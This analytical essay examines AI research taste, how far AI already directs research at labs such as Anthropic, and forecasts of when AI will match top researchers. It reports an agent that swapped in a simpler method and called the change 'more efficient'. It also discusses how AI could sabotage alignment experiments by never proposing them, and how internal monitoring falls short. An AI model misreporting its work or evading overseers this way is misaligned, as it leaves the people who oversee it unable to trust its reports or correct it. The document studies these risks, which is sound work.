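Station's agents wrote 24 proposals on the game question that didn't overlap with the paper's findings. One of that paper's authors gave 75% of them 1 or 2 out of 5 because they dwelt on minor details. The reviewer may have favoured the paper's own approach, but Du and Chung saw a similar problem in the agents' work on recurrent networks. The agents often tried to improve memory performance, which gave them a number to raise, while the original researchers had explained how the networks forget. Du and Chung call this the streetlight effect, the habit of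 searching where it is easiest to look.

The agents also made what Du and Chung believe is a new discovery. A model can pass on a trait, such as a preference for cats, to another model through training data that never mentions it. In one setting this transfer failed, and the agents got it to work by training only the early layers of the receiving model. But Du and Chung had to search the agents' output for promising findings and check them, so human taste still helped produce the result.

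*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) let AI models choose even the research question. Six models each received seven recent papers on language processing and their code. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments, set a threshold for success in each, estimated the chance of meeting it, and ranked the five. Other agents then ran each experiment, using one chip for at most 45 minutes, and three models judged the results.

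Of the 415 experiments, the judges rated 194 (47%) as sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of these also went beyond the paper in a way most researchers wouldn't have thought of. About two-thirds of all experiments extended the paper, and 5% opened a new direction. Agents working on the same paper often proposed the same test.

The agents' rankings were not much use. An agent's top-ranked experiment was the judges' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment the agent had written down first was the favourite about as often, and the obvious ideas tended to come first. The agents' forecasts were better than always predicting the average success rate but, as far as Kanke could tell, no better than those of another copy of the same model that had read only the paper and the five descriptions.

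Nobody has given people the same task, so *rTaste* can't show how far agents are from human researchers. Two of the three judges were also among the models under test, and the judges tended to prefer obvious experiments, so they may have undervalued unusual ones. Every experiment ran regardless of its ranking, and an agent might choose more carefully if its choice decided how to spend a budget.

### Do agents do worse as people settle less?

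| Task | Settled by people | Left to the agents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong training | Problem, data, score, vague directions | Methods | 97% of the gap recovered, against 23% for two people |
| Ten kinds of misbehaviour | Benchmarks and training limits | Methods | Beat single-attempt human ideas on all seven problems compared |
| Station's rediscovery questions | Broad question and materials | Narrower questions, methods, conclusions | 63% of withheld findings |
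| Unpublished questions | Question and form of the report | Hypotheses, data, methods, conclusions | Both papers rejected |
| Experiments inspired by a paper | Paper and size of experiment | Question, test, threshold | 47% sound, valuable and new, but weak ranking |

The results look worse towards the bottom of the table, but the rows use different measures of success. A conference paper has to meet a much higher standard than a 45-minute experiment, and the models and budgets also differ. If the agents in *rTaste* had needed to turn their ideas into full papers, they might have failed as badly as those in Kirgis and colleagues' trials.

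Comparisons within a single study are more reliable, and they show that more human decisions don't always help. Station did worst when its agents had to decide which networks to train as well as how to study them. That fits the pattern of agents doing better when humans decide more, although it is only one question. But a fixed workflow made the weak-to-strong agents worse, and human starting ideas made no difference in Chen and colleagues' study.

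A quick, trustworthy score seems to matter more. In the August study, an agent that chose a bad method lost about half an hour of training before it saw the score. The personas agent settled on a choice too early and spent most of the next five days defending it. This difference would also explain why agents can do well at programming and badly at open research, as expected from the argument about checking.

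### Poor choices, misread evidence or lost context

Whether the agents' failures show a lack of taste depends on the definition. Olah defines taste narrowly as the ability to choose good problems. By that definition, the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' trials had some taste, since their first hypotheses resembled the researchers' own. Nanda's definition also includes designing experiments and interpreting results, and by that standard they had much less, because they chose unsuitable data and drew conclusions it couldn't support. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgement, or had become locked into an early belief.

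There is fairly strong evidence that AI agents misread their results. *Agon* (2026), an account of another automated research system, describes agents that drop a direction after one negative result, where a human researcher would suspect a bug because first attempts so rarely work. *Agon* attributes this to a lack of motivation, but underestimating how often first attempts fail would be enough to explain it. Suppose that an idea has a 50% chance of being good, and that a first attempt always fails if the idea is bad. The more often first attempts at good ideas also fail, the less one failure should lower that 50%.

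| Chance that a first attempt fails even though the idea is good | Chance that the idea is good after one failure |
|---|---|
| 80% | 44% |
| 10% | 9% |

The more often a researcher expects bugs, the less one failed experiment should lower her confidence in an idea. An agent could therefore reason correctly and still abandon a good idea, because it doesn't know how often experiments go wrong and published papers rarely report it.

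In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) also recorded errors in the opposite direction. They had agents try to take four ideas from hypothesis to finished paper, and three attempts failed. Sometimes the agents declared success despite obvious failures. In one project, an agent had to combine two methods that help a program plan ahead. When training stalled at 1% of its steps, the agent substituted a simpler, familiar method and described the change as more efficient. Results from that method would not have tested the original idea.

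Trehan and Chopra list weak taste in designing experiments as a separate failure, alongside poor knowledge of the field, loss of memory during long tasks and defaulting to whatever was common in the training data. One of the four projects became a paper at a conference for AI-written research, which accepted 48 of 254 submissions. People had helped choose all four ideas and usually decided when to stop a failing experiment. The models were older than those in the other studies, so some of these problems may be smaller now.

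Lost context explains some of the failures but probably not the main ones. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' trials forgot instructions about page limits and how long to explore. However, although a software bug wiped one agent's working memory 14 times and the other's five, their papers were about equally bad. Their AI reviewers had also raised the most serious criticisms, but the agents gave these no more weight than minor complaints.

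Station's supervisor and regular reflections improved its results without any change in the underlying models, so better organisation can correct part of the problem, though not always easily. Kirgis and colleagues also tried to enforce a minimum period of exploration, but they let a second agent waive the rule, and both agents still settled too early.

Agents may also lack experience that instructions can't supply. In *rTaste*, reading the code and searching the literature didn't measurably improve an agent's forecasts. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that records of past experiments in the same setting greatly improved predictions. None of the open-ended trials gave agents a research group's records of earlier failures, which may be what the original authors had and the agents lacked.

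Researchers could separate these explanations by repeating the trials on unpublished questions and changing one thing each time. In one version the original authors would choose the datasets, in another they would interpret the first results, and in a third the agent would receive their notes on earlier failed work. If only the notes helped, the agent would have been lacking experience, which a lab could supply from its logs.

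### Trying many cheap ideas

Anthropic suggests that agents may not need taste if they can test enough ideas. Wen and colleagues argue that if taste means only picking directions that turn out well, a lab may just need a diverse set of directions. Some of the weak-to-strong agents succeeded in directions that the researchers had expected to fail and that a person with firm opinions might never have tried.

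If a fraction *p* of ideas work, the chance of finding at least one in *n* tries is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

An agent can make up for worse taste by testing more ideas, if the tests are cheap. If a researcher with good taste picks ideas that work 10% of the time and an agent picks ideas that work 2.5% of the time, the researcher must test 22 ideas for a 90% chance of at least one success, and the agent must test 91. If each test takes half an hour on one chip, as in Chen and colleagues' study, the agent's 69 extra tests take about 35 chip-hours, which would cost much less than a researcher's time.

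If each test takes 1,000 chips for a week, the extra tests take about 11.6 million chip-hours. A lab with limited experiment compute couldn't run many searches of that kind. It could search at small scale first, but the weak-to-strong method that failed on Claude Sonnet 4 had worked well on a small model.

A search this wide also needs a reliable score. Suppose a test detects 80% of good ideas but also passes 5% of bad ones. Both searches find about two good ideas on average, but the researcher also gets one false success, while the agent gets more than four, so most of the agent's apparent discoveries are wrong. Testing the apparent successes again helps only if the errors come from chance. If the score has a flaw that a bad method can exploit, the method will pass every time, and a longer search is more likely to find the flaw.

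Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by using several benchmarks and hiding one from their agents. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others. The researchers used their own judgement to decide what to measure, and they expect this to get harder because some failures appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, so each test would need many long runs. They suggest training a model to predict which methods are worth testing, which would make the search depend on taste again.

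Cheap trials can therefore replace much of the tactical taste needed to pick methods, if somebody has built a sound and inexpensive test. Kirgis and colleagues' trials had no such test, so more attempts would have given the agents more results to misread. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading labs is open-ended in this way. If most of it involves raising well-defined scores, agents could speed it up a great deal while still failing at the kind of research those two questions required.

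## Checking who sets research direction inside the labs

Tests of skill can't show who sets a lab's research direction, because labs may let AI make these decisions before or after it has the skill to make them well. Finding out requires evidence from inside the labs about who proposes the work, who chooses between proposals, and how well the people who approve the proposals understand them. The labs have published some figures on how much of their research AI does, but very little on those questions.

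### Anthropic's automation index

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which introduced the company's R&D Automation Index in September 2026. The index uses the scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after a US government database that breaks jobs into tasks. Epoch's researchers listed more than 60 AI research tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5.

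| Level | What AI contributes | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | All the work |
| 1 | Occasional help, such as looking things up | The work, much as before |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of it and review everything |
| 3 ("collaborates") | Does large parts of the task | Direct it closely and make the decisions |
| 4 ("leads") | Does most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct the course and approve the result |
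| 5 ("autonomous") | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3, where Claude collaborates, or level 4, where it leads. Campbell (2026) explains in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that this total includes the 26%, so Claude collaborated on roughly 64% and played a smaller part in the rest. No area that Anthropic measured had reached level 5.

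At level 4 the request still comes from a person, although "leads" sounds as if Claude decides what to study. In the sparse-attention example, the researcher might ask an agent to find out whether sparse attention makes long texts practical. The agent would pick the patterns, write the code, run the experiments and hand in a result, while she corrected it along the way and approved the outcome. She would give up many tactical choices but keep the strategic choice of what to study. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the same share of work as "driven by" Claude, which leaves out the supervision.

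The scale also has no level for an AI that proposes the problem while a person approves it. At level 5, an AI would identify a problem, work out what to do about it, then develop, test and deploy a solution with nobody involved. If a lab's agents wrote every research question and a manager approved each one, the work would still count as level 4. The index could therefore stay the same while AI took over setting direction. It could also rise to nearly 100% while people still chose every problem, and Anthropic has described such a future, in which people spend most of their time on the few percent of the work that involves setting direction and Claude does the rest.

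Anthropic's own models rated the work, using Slack messages and internal documents. These records are a poor guide to who had an idea, because a researcher may post Claude's suggestion, or Claude may write up a plan a researcher dictated. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that having AI evaluate AI's work is risky. Epoch's researchers call even their own ratings quite subjective.

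Small rating errors could change the 26% figure substantially. If the rater moved one in ten level 3 tasks up to level 4, it would rise to about 32%. But a constant bias couldn't produce a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, so the trend is more reliable than the 26% figure.

The trend might still overstate how much work has moved from people to AI. Anthropic says its staff use Claude for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to a class of software errors, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. Suppose AI leads one of a lab's 100 pieces of work. If the lab adds 34 AI-led pieces and people continue with the other 99, AI's share rises from 1% to 26% (35 of 134). That matches the rise at Anthropic, even though people have given up no decisions. Anthropic hasn't published enough detail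 to show how much of its increase came from such added work.

Anthropic could help by publishing separate ratings for the tasks that need taste, which Epoch's researchers divided more finely than the others. One of these tasks is deciding whether to scale up a particular recipe for post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. Those ratings might still miss a change in how labs work, because Epoch's list describes research as people do it now. If agents tested every idea instead of choosing between them, the task of choosing would disappear from the records, and the ratings wouldn't show that people had stopped doing it.

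### OpenAI's research intern

In a September 2026 post, *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said it had built an automated research intern. By this it means a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also said that people still set its research priorities.

The intern claim covers implementation and perhaps some tactical taste, because a task is well defined only after someone has chosen the problem and decided what would count as an answer. The statement about priorities is about who has authority, and OpenAI's staff could truthfully make it even if they took most of their priorities from a model's suggestions.

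The technology writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's chart as showing flat performance on real research tasks. If he is right, the company's progress has mostly come on work that people can specify in advance, as the argument about checking predicts. That would give OpenAI a reason to keep people in charge, but it wouldn't show that OpenAI does so, since a lab may let agents choose research directions because they are quick and always available. Flat performance today is also weak evidence about the company's plans, which include an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

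### Whether faster progress shows who is directing it

If research could move only as fast as people could direct it, AI help would speed it up until it reached that limit. A lab that keeps accelerating either hasn't reached the limit or has found a way around it.

Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document published with the model in September 2026, Anthropic reported finding no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, cites the same card for a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

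Evidence from November has largely superseded that finding. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They tentatively attribute 80% of the acceleration to AI.

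METR's estimate and the system card disagree less than they seem to. If progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have reached 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI would then have multiplied its progress by 2/1.2, or about 1.7, which is less than a doubling. But Anthropic no longer relies on the distinction between progress doubling and AI doubling it. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company says in its latest filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed the threshold, given the current pace of progress and what it expects from its next models.

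The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other labs' models. The philosopher Toby Ord also estimates about 1.4, because part of the jump in scores came from a much larger training run. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR considers this very weak evidence. The staff put little effort into their answers, and one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to the whole company. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

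These figures are all about speed. METR's report offers only a few clues about who sets research direction, and most suggest that people are still in charge. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger part. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, whose reply appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), interprets METR's conclusion as being that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

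One researcher's comment to METR is harder to classify. According to 80,000 Hours, the researcher said some of the company's promising new leads came from how easily staff can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". In this account, people supply the ideas and choose among them by experimental results. They haven't given Claude authority over research direction, but they aren't using much taste either. If Claude began supplying the ideas too, the process would look almost the same from outside.

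### How human choice becomes a formality

Suppose a research lead has to choose five new projects. The lab's agents have produced 200 ideas, more than she can read, so a model picks 20, writes half a page on each and marks the five it recommends. She can choose any of the 20 or send the list back. She formally has full authority over the choice, but the model has rejected 180 of the ideas before she sees the list.

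A rough measure of her part in the decision compares how much she narrows the options with how much the whole process narrows them:

people's share of the narrowing = log(*s*/*c*) / log(*n*/*c*)

Here *n* is the number of ideas, *s* the number shortlisted and *c* the number chosen. If she chooses 5 ideas from a shortlist of 20, out of 200 in total, her share is 38%. If the agents produce 2,000 ideas and she still has time to read only 20, it falls to 23%. If she always accepts the five recommendations without weighing them, her real share is zero, although she signs every approval.

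The formula counts every idea as a serious candidate. If most of the 200 are obviously bad, rejecting them takes little judgement, and her share is larger than 38% suggests. She may also have chosen the question the agents were trying to answer, which rules out far more ideas than any shortlist does. The measure is most useful for following one team over time. If the human share falls each quarter while the wording of the team's approval policy stays the same, the policy no longer describes how the team chooses.

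The summaries matter as much as the shortlist, because a lead who reads half a page about a project depends on the model to include the failed runs and changes of plan. In one of Trehan and Chopra's trials, an agent switched to a simpler method after training stalled and described the change as more efficient. A lead who saw only that description might well have put more compute into an idea that the agent had never tested.

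Anthropic reports that staff working with its models have come up with far more ideas, initiatives and tools than the company can pursue, and that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. It has partly solved the review problem by having Claude automatically check every proposed change to its code. The equivalent for research would be to let Claude sort the ideas. That may be sensible, since somebody has to reject most of them, but the same family of models would then both write the ideas and decide which ones people see.

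Its safety monitoring shows the scale. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automatic system flagged one or two transcripts in every 1,000 for further checks, or roughly 100,000 a week, and passed about 50 of those to people, who therefore looked at one transcript in every one to two million. The system looks for dangerous behaviour, not poor research choices, but staff checking the agents' choices of experiment would face the same volume. The agents also make more choices between checks than they used to. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the coding agent Claude Code was working on its own for longer.

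Competition makes careful review harder to justify. A lab whose staff read the underlying results before approving a project will start fewer projects than a lab that accepts the summaries. Anthropic says that companies have to make hard decisions about safety under competitive pressure, and that pausing alone would mainly change which lab is ahead. A lab that slowed down to understand its own projects would have the same problem.

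People can also lose track of work they started themselves. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks, they don't understand why, and they realise they have no idea what they have been doing. That is a single remark, and other employees are enthusiastic. But someone in that position can approve the next step without being able to judge it.

### Signs that an outsider could check

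Several signs together, but no single number, could show whether people are choosing a lab's research direction, especially if the lab recorded them the same way for a year or two.

| Sign | What would suggest that people are choosing | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| How often people overrule AI proposals | They overrule some expensive projects as well as minor ones | Good proposals also bring the rate down |
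| Recorded reasons | Staff write them before work starts, and use evidence that wasn't in the AI's summary | A model may have written the reasons |
| Who wrote the options | People contribute some of the options, and some of theirs win | Staff may submit a model's ideas as their own |
| Explaining a project unaided | Staff can say why it beat the alternatives without asking a model | They may be repeating the summary |
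| How researchers spend their time | They spend hours on raw results and on comparing projects | Long hours don't guarantee good judgement |

The last row draws on *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which proposes tracking how researchers divide their time and how much of a lab's research spending goes to capital instead of staff. Both measures would show automation that benchmarks miss.

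The overrule rate, the share of the AI's proposals that staff reject, is the easiest sign to collect but also the easiest to misread. If staff reject only 3%, the AI may be excellent or the staff may not be paying attention. To help tell which, a lab could show staff the AI's recommendation on a random half of a batch of proposals and hide it on the rest. If staff approved 90% of the recommended proposals when they could see the recommendation and 60% of similarly recommended ones when they couldn't, seeing the recommendation would account for the 30-point difference. With 100 recommended proposals in each group, the margin of error on that difference would be about 11 points, so the test would need few enough proposals to run in a few weeks. The lab could also include some proposals with a known flaw, such as a missing comparison, and count how many the staff catch.

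A strong effect could be reasonable, since reviewers should give weight to recommendations from a model with a good record. It would be worrying if staff approved whatever the model recommended and also approved most of the flawed proposals, because then nobody would be catching mistakes.

Toner and colleagues point out that outsiders learn about automation inside the labs almost entirely from what companies choose to publish. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access similar to that of its own risk staff. METR's assessment shows both the value and the limits of such access. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research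 group says* reports METR's view that the public version of the risk report understated the acceleration. Readers can't check this because Anthropic removed so much of the evidence.

McCandlish defends the redactions by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. That is a serious reason to withhold an account of what drives the speed-up. It hardly applies to an overrule rate, or to the share of projects that began as an AI's suggestion, since neither would help a competitor train a better model. A lab that wanted to show that its people set direction could publish these numbers with little commercial risk.

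### Whether people should keep the authority

Setting research direction includes deciding how much effort goes to safety and what the next system is trained to do. Anthropic reports that in one week of July 2026, about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development went to safety work. The share was about 12% for the part of that research that AI drives. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative and notes that some safety research relies more on people's expertise than on compute.

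These figures don't suggest that agents neglect safety, since safety's share was higher where AI drove the work. But they cover only one week, and people may have decided what those agents worked on. The risk is in what agents would choose for themselves. As the previous section described, they do best on problems with a quick, trustworthy score, and Station's agents drifted towards problems with a score they could raise. Much safety research has no such score. An AI that put compute wherever it could measure progress would tend to give less to those questions, even if it had no objection to safety. *TASTE*, which tests judgement of safety proposals, also found today's models well short of experienced researchers.

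Some AI systems might also have aims of their own. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, from the newsletter astrangeattractor, warns that AI systems could sabotage alignment experiments. Even an agent that only writes code can do this, but the person who chose the experiment knows what it was meant to test and may notice if it doesn't. If the AI also chooses the experiments, it can avoid an unwelcome test by never proposing it, leaving no suspicious result to investigate.

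The best counterargument is that people don't choose projects very well. The researchers in *TASTE* agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance before they discussed their judgements. If an AI became clearly better at picking projects, a lab that insisted on human picks would waste compute, including compute for safety work. Anthropic says that well-aligned models with enough research taste might find solutions to the alignment problem that people haven't, and might even be wise enough to halt development if they found none.

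The disagreement depends on whether anyone can verify an AI's aims as well as its skill. Every test of taste in this field measures skill. A model could score above the best researchers on all of them and still steer a lab towards a goal that its staff would reject, and its high scores would make them less inclined to question it. As long as nobody can reliably check a model's aims, its better judgement is a good reason to take its advice but only a weak reason to let it decide alone.

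A lab can also set a rule that reserves a short list of decisions for named people, and use AI judgement almost everywhere else. The list could include how to divide compute between safety and other work, what to train the next model for, and which safety tests that model has to pass. If a lab made 200 such decisions a year and each took 16 hours of senior staff time, the total would be 3,200 hours, or about two people working full time. If people also had to approve every small experiment, a lab whose agents ran 500,000 a year would need nearly 280 full-time reviewers, assuming an hour per review. Requiring human approval therefore suits strategic choices, but it would quickly turn into rubber-stamping if a lab applied it to tactical ones.

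Decisions reserved for people still depend on what agents report. If agents choose the experiments and write up the results, the people who allocate compute see only the evidence the agents gathered. A lab could reduce this dependence by having some staff run and interpret experiments themselves, even when agents would be faster, so that somebody can tell when a summary is wrong. A lab under pressure might drop this practice first because it is slower.

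A company can also change its own rules or delay acting on them. Anthropic had planned to take specific steps by the time it reached its two-years-in-one threshold, including making its models harder to steal and monitoring all of its AI development. 80,000 Hours reports that when Anthropic said it had crossed the threshold, it added only that it was evaluating the implications. Shortly before, McCandlish had promised that the company would soon publish its own analysis and new safety measures.

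## Estimating how long humans keep an edge

If AI automates coding before taste, people will for a time contribute to AI research mainly by choosing and interpreting experiments. This period will start when AI can do all of a lab's coding and end when AI matches the lab's best researchers. The AI Futures Project calls these milestones the Automated Coder and the superhuman AI researcher. Its forecasts for the Automated Coder have moved by years in both directions since April 2025, but its members have mostly expected a short gap between the milestones.

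### Why a late start can mean a short gap

Models can improve at research while they are still learning to code, so a delay in automating coding doesn't have to delay taste:

gap = year AI matches the best researchers − year AI automates coding

The gap runs from when AI automates coding to when it matches the best researchers' taste, and it is zero if AI matches their taste first. Suppose AI will match it in 2033. If AI automates coding in 2028, people keep their edge for five years. If long software projects turn out to be harder than expected and AI automates coding only in 2032, people keep it for one year. A delay in automating coding lengthens the gap only if the same obstacle delays taste even more.

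Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, expected the first superhuman coder to have at least the research taste of a median researcher at a frontier lab, although their definition didn't require it. Kokotajlo has suggested another reason the gap might be short if AI automates coding late. Labs would have accumulated vast amounts of compute by then, so progress might be extremely fast. The AI Futures Model tends to produce the opposite pattern, in which a short gap follows early automation, and Kokotajlo isn't sure the model is right about this.

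Subtracting one forecast date from the other can also overstate the gap. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview published in August 2026, Lifland gave a median of about 2032 for the Automated Coder and a median about three years later for AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task. But his median for the time between the two was about 1.25 years.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose that five futures are equally likely:

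| Years until AI automates coding | Gap in years | Years until AI matches the experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 6 | 1 | 7 |
| 10 | 1 | 11 |
| 20 | 10 | 30 |

The median for coding is 6 years and the median for matching the experts is 9, but the median gap between the two milestones is 1 year. A few long gaps push back the later date without changing the typical gap. Lifland's forecast also allows for a long gap, with a median of two years from the Automated Coder to superintelligence but about a 20% chance of more than ten.

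He seems to have recorded the interview several months before it came out, because the dates he gives in it are later than those he published in April and August. The interview dates also refer to general ability, so his median gap to an AI that only matches the best AI researchers would probably be shorter than 1.25 years.

### Four years of human work in four months

*AI 2027* has the shortest of the early forecasts, a median of 0.3 years, or about four months. Kokotajlo and Lifland combined their four cases into a 15% chance that people working without AI would need no time, and otherwise a median of four years, with an 80% range of 1.5 to 10 years. They then applied their multipliers, 5 at the start and 25 at the end.

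If the speed-up grows at a steady percentage rate as the work proceeds, then:

calendar time = human-only time × (1/5 − 1/25) / ln(25/5) ≈ 0.1 × human-only time

Four years of human work would therefore take about 0.4 years, and the 15% chance of no gap lowers the overall median to about 0.3 years. Ten years of human work would take only about a year, close to the forecast's 90th percentile of 0.95 years. With speed-ups of 2 and 10, four years of human work would take one year.

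Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked four professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch, whose median estimate was 0.55 years, with a range from 0 to 2.1. All these figures assume that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that training compute stays fixed. In the interview, Lifland said that the human-only times were the weakest part of the method, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them.

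### The revisions of 2025 and 2026

The AI Futures Project has since changed its forecasts several times. The April 2025 row below is for the superhuman coder, and the other rows are for the Automated Coder, a milestone that is easier to reach.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | About early 2031 |
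| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later, mostly because it had corrected its model, which had overestimated how much AI would speed up research before it automated coding. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's date more than a year earlier, and Lifland's by a similar amount.

In the December model, the gap depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's taste is when coding is automated, and how quickly its taste improves afterwards. The post announcing the model gives no median for the gap, but it does give Lifland's estimate of the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence. He put a 30% chance on less than a year and 60% on less than three years. AI would match the best researchers before it became superintelligent, so his estimate implies at least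 a 60% chance that the gap is under three years. His figures were higher than the model's own 26% and 43%, partly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design and manufacturing.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added a simpler way to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, which leaves out research taste. They take the speed-up that AI gives programmers, subtract 1, and assume that the result doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated a speed-up of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 at the milestone. Getting from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

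The August revisions affected the gap in both directions. The AI Futures Project began to simulate the training run that a lab needs before it can benefit from better software, which made very fast progress less likely. It also expected taste to improve faster after seeing early results from P-Zero Research, which tests models' research taste. Lifland raised his estimate of taste's rate of improvement by about 10%. Halstead's estimate was 17% higher than Lifland's new one, and Kokotajlo's was 30% higher. Halstead noted that Claude Opus 5 had matched human experts on P-Zero's tasks, but those tasks have results that people can check.

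All three forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible. A pause by the labs or a government would postpone both dates, so people would keep their edge for longer without being any better at research.

The group also checks *AI 2027* against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. The gap lasts five months in the scenario, from March to August 2027, and would last about seven or eight at these slower paces. But these measures mostly track general progress, so they can't show whether taste is on schedule.

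### The forecasts after METR's assessment

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic to calculate that AI alone had multiplied the company's pace of progress by 1.7, five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Even the most aggressive of the three August forecasts, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development.

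They reached their dates in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher | What it tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | Taste, as the model estimates it |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 | General usefulness |
| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 | Research tasks of all kinds |
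| Extend the speed-up gained per point of general ability | July or December 2027 | General ability |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own progress | Some time in 2027 | General ability, if software progress sustains itself |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 | Taste and coding separately |

Only the straight-line extension of taste and the AI Futures Model treat taste as a separate skill. In both, taste rises with effective compute, so neither date is based on observing models choose research projects. The methods also share much of their evidence. Several depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's figures about itself, so an error in either would change several dates at once.

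A superhuman AI researcher must, by definition, also be able to do all the coding. If it arrives by the end of 2027, the whole gap must fall within the fourteen months after the November update, and the update doesn't rule out a gap of zero.

The group published quickly because it thought the subject urgent. It warned of possible modelling errors but thought them very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions. The dates depend heavily on a few inputs. For example, when Lifland and colleagues also required the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the AI Futures Model's date moved past February.

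People may keep contributing after AI reaches the milestone. Lifland and colleagues describe it as roughly the point where a company would rather fire all its researchers and keep its AIs than have the world's best researchers and no AI. A company in that position might still do better with both AIs and researchers. Lifland made the same point about the Automated Coder in his interview, saying that people would still be useful for coding after AI could replace them.

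### Halving and doubling the inputs

The AI Futures Model's date is earlier than the straight-line date partly because it usually starts with better taste. In its median case, AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. A small calculation shows how much the starting level matters:

gap in years = log₂(best researcher's taste / AI's starting taste) / doublings of taste per year

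Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in August that the best researcher has four times the taste of the median one. If that's right, and AI has median taste when it automates coding, its taste must double twice to match the best researcher's. That would take two years if its taste doubles once a year.

The assumption that taste doubles once a year has some basis. In the median case of the December 2025 model, taste doubles about once for every four doublings of effective compute. One doubling a year therefore requires effective compute to grow about 16-fold a year, with roughly threefold growth from better software and fivefold from bigger training runs. With training compute fixed, taste would double only about 0.4 times a year and the gap would be five years, close to the four years of human-only work in *AI 2027*.

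| AI's taste when it automates coding | 0.5 doublings a year | 1 doubling a year | 2 doublings a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the median researcher's (about the 6th percentile) | 6 years | 3 years | 1.5 years |
| The median researcher's | 4 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| Twice the median researcher's (about the 94th percentile) | 2 years | 1 year | 6 months |

The gap is inversely proportional to the rate. Halving the starting level adds one doubling, which takes a year in the middle column, and doubling the starting level removes one. If both inputs could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the gap could be anything from six months to six years.

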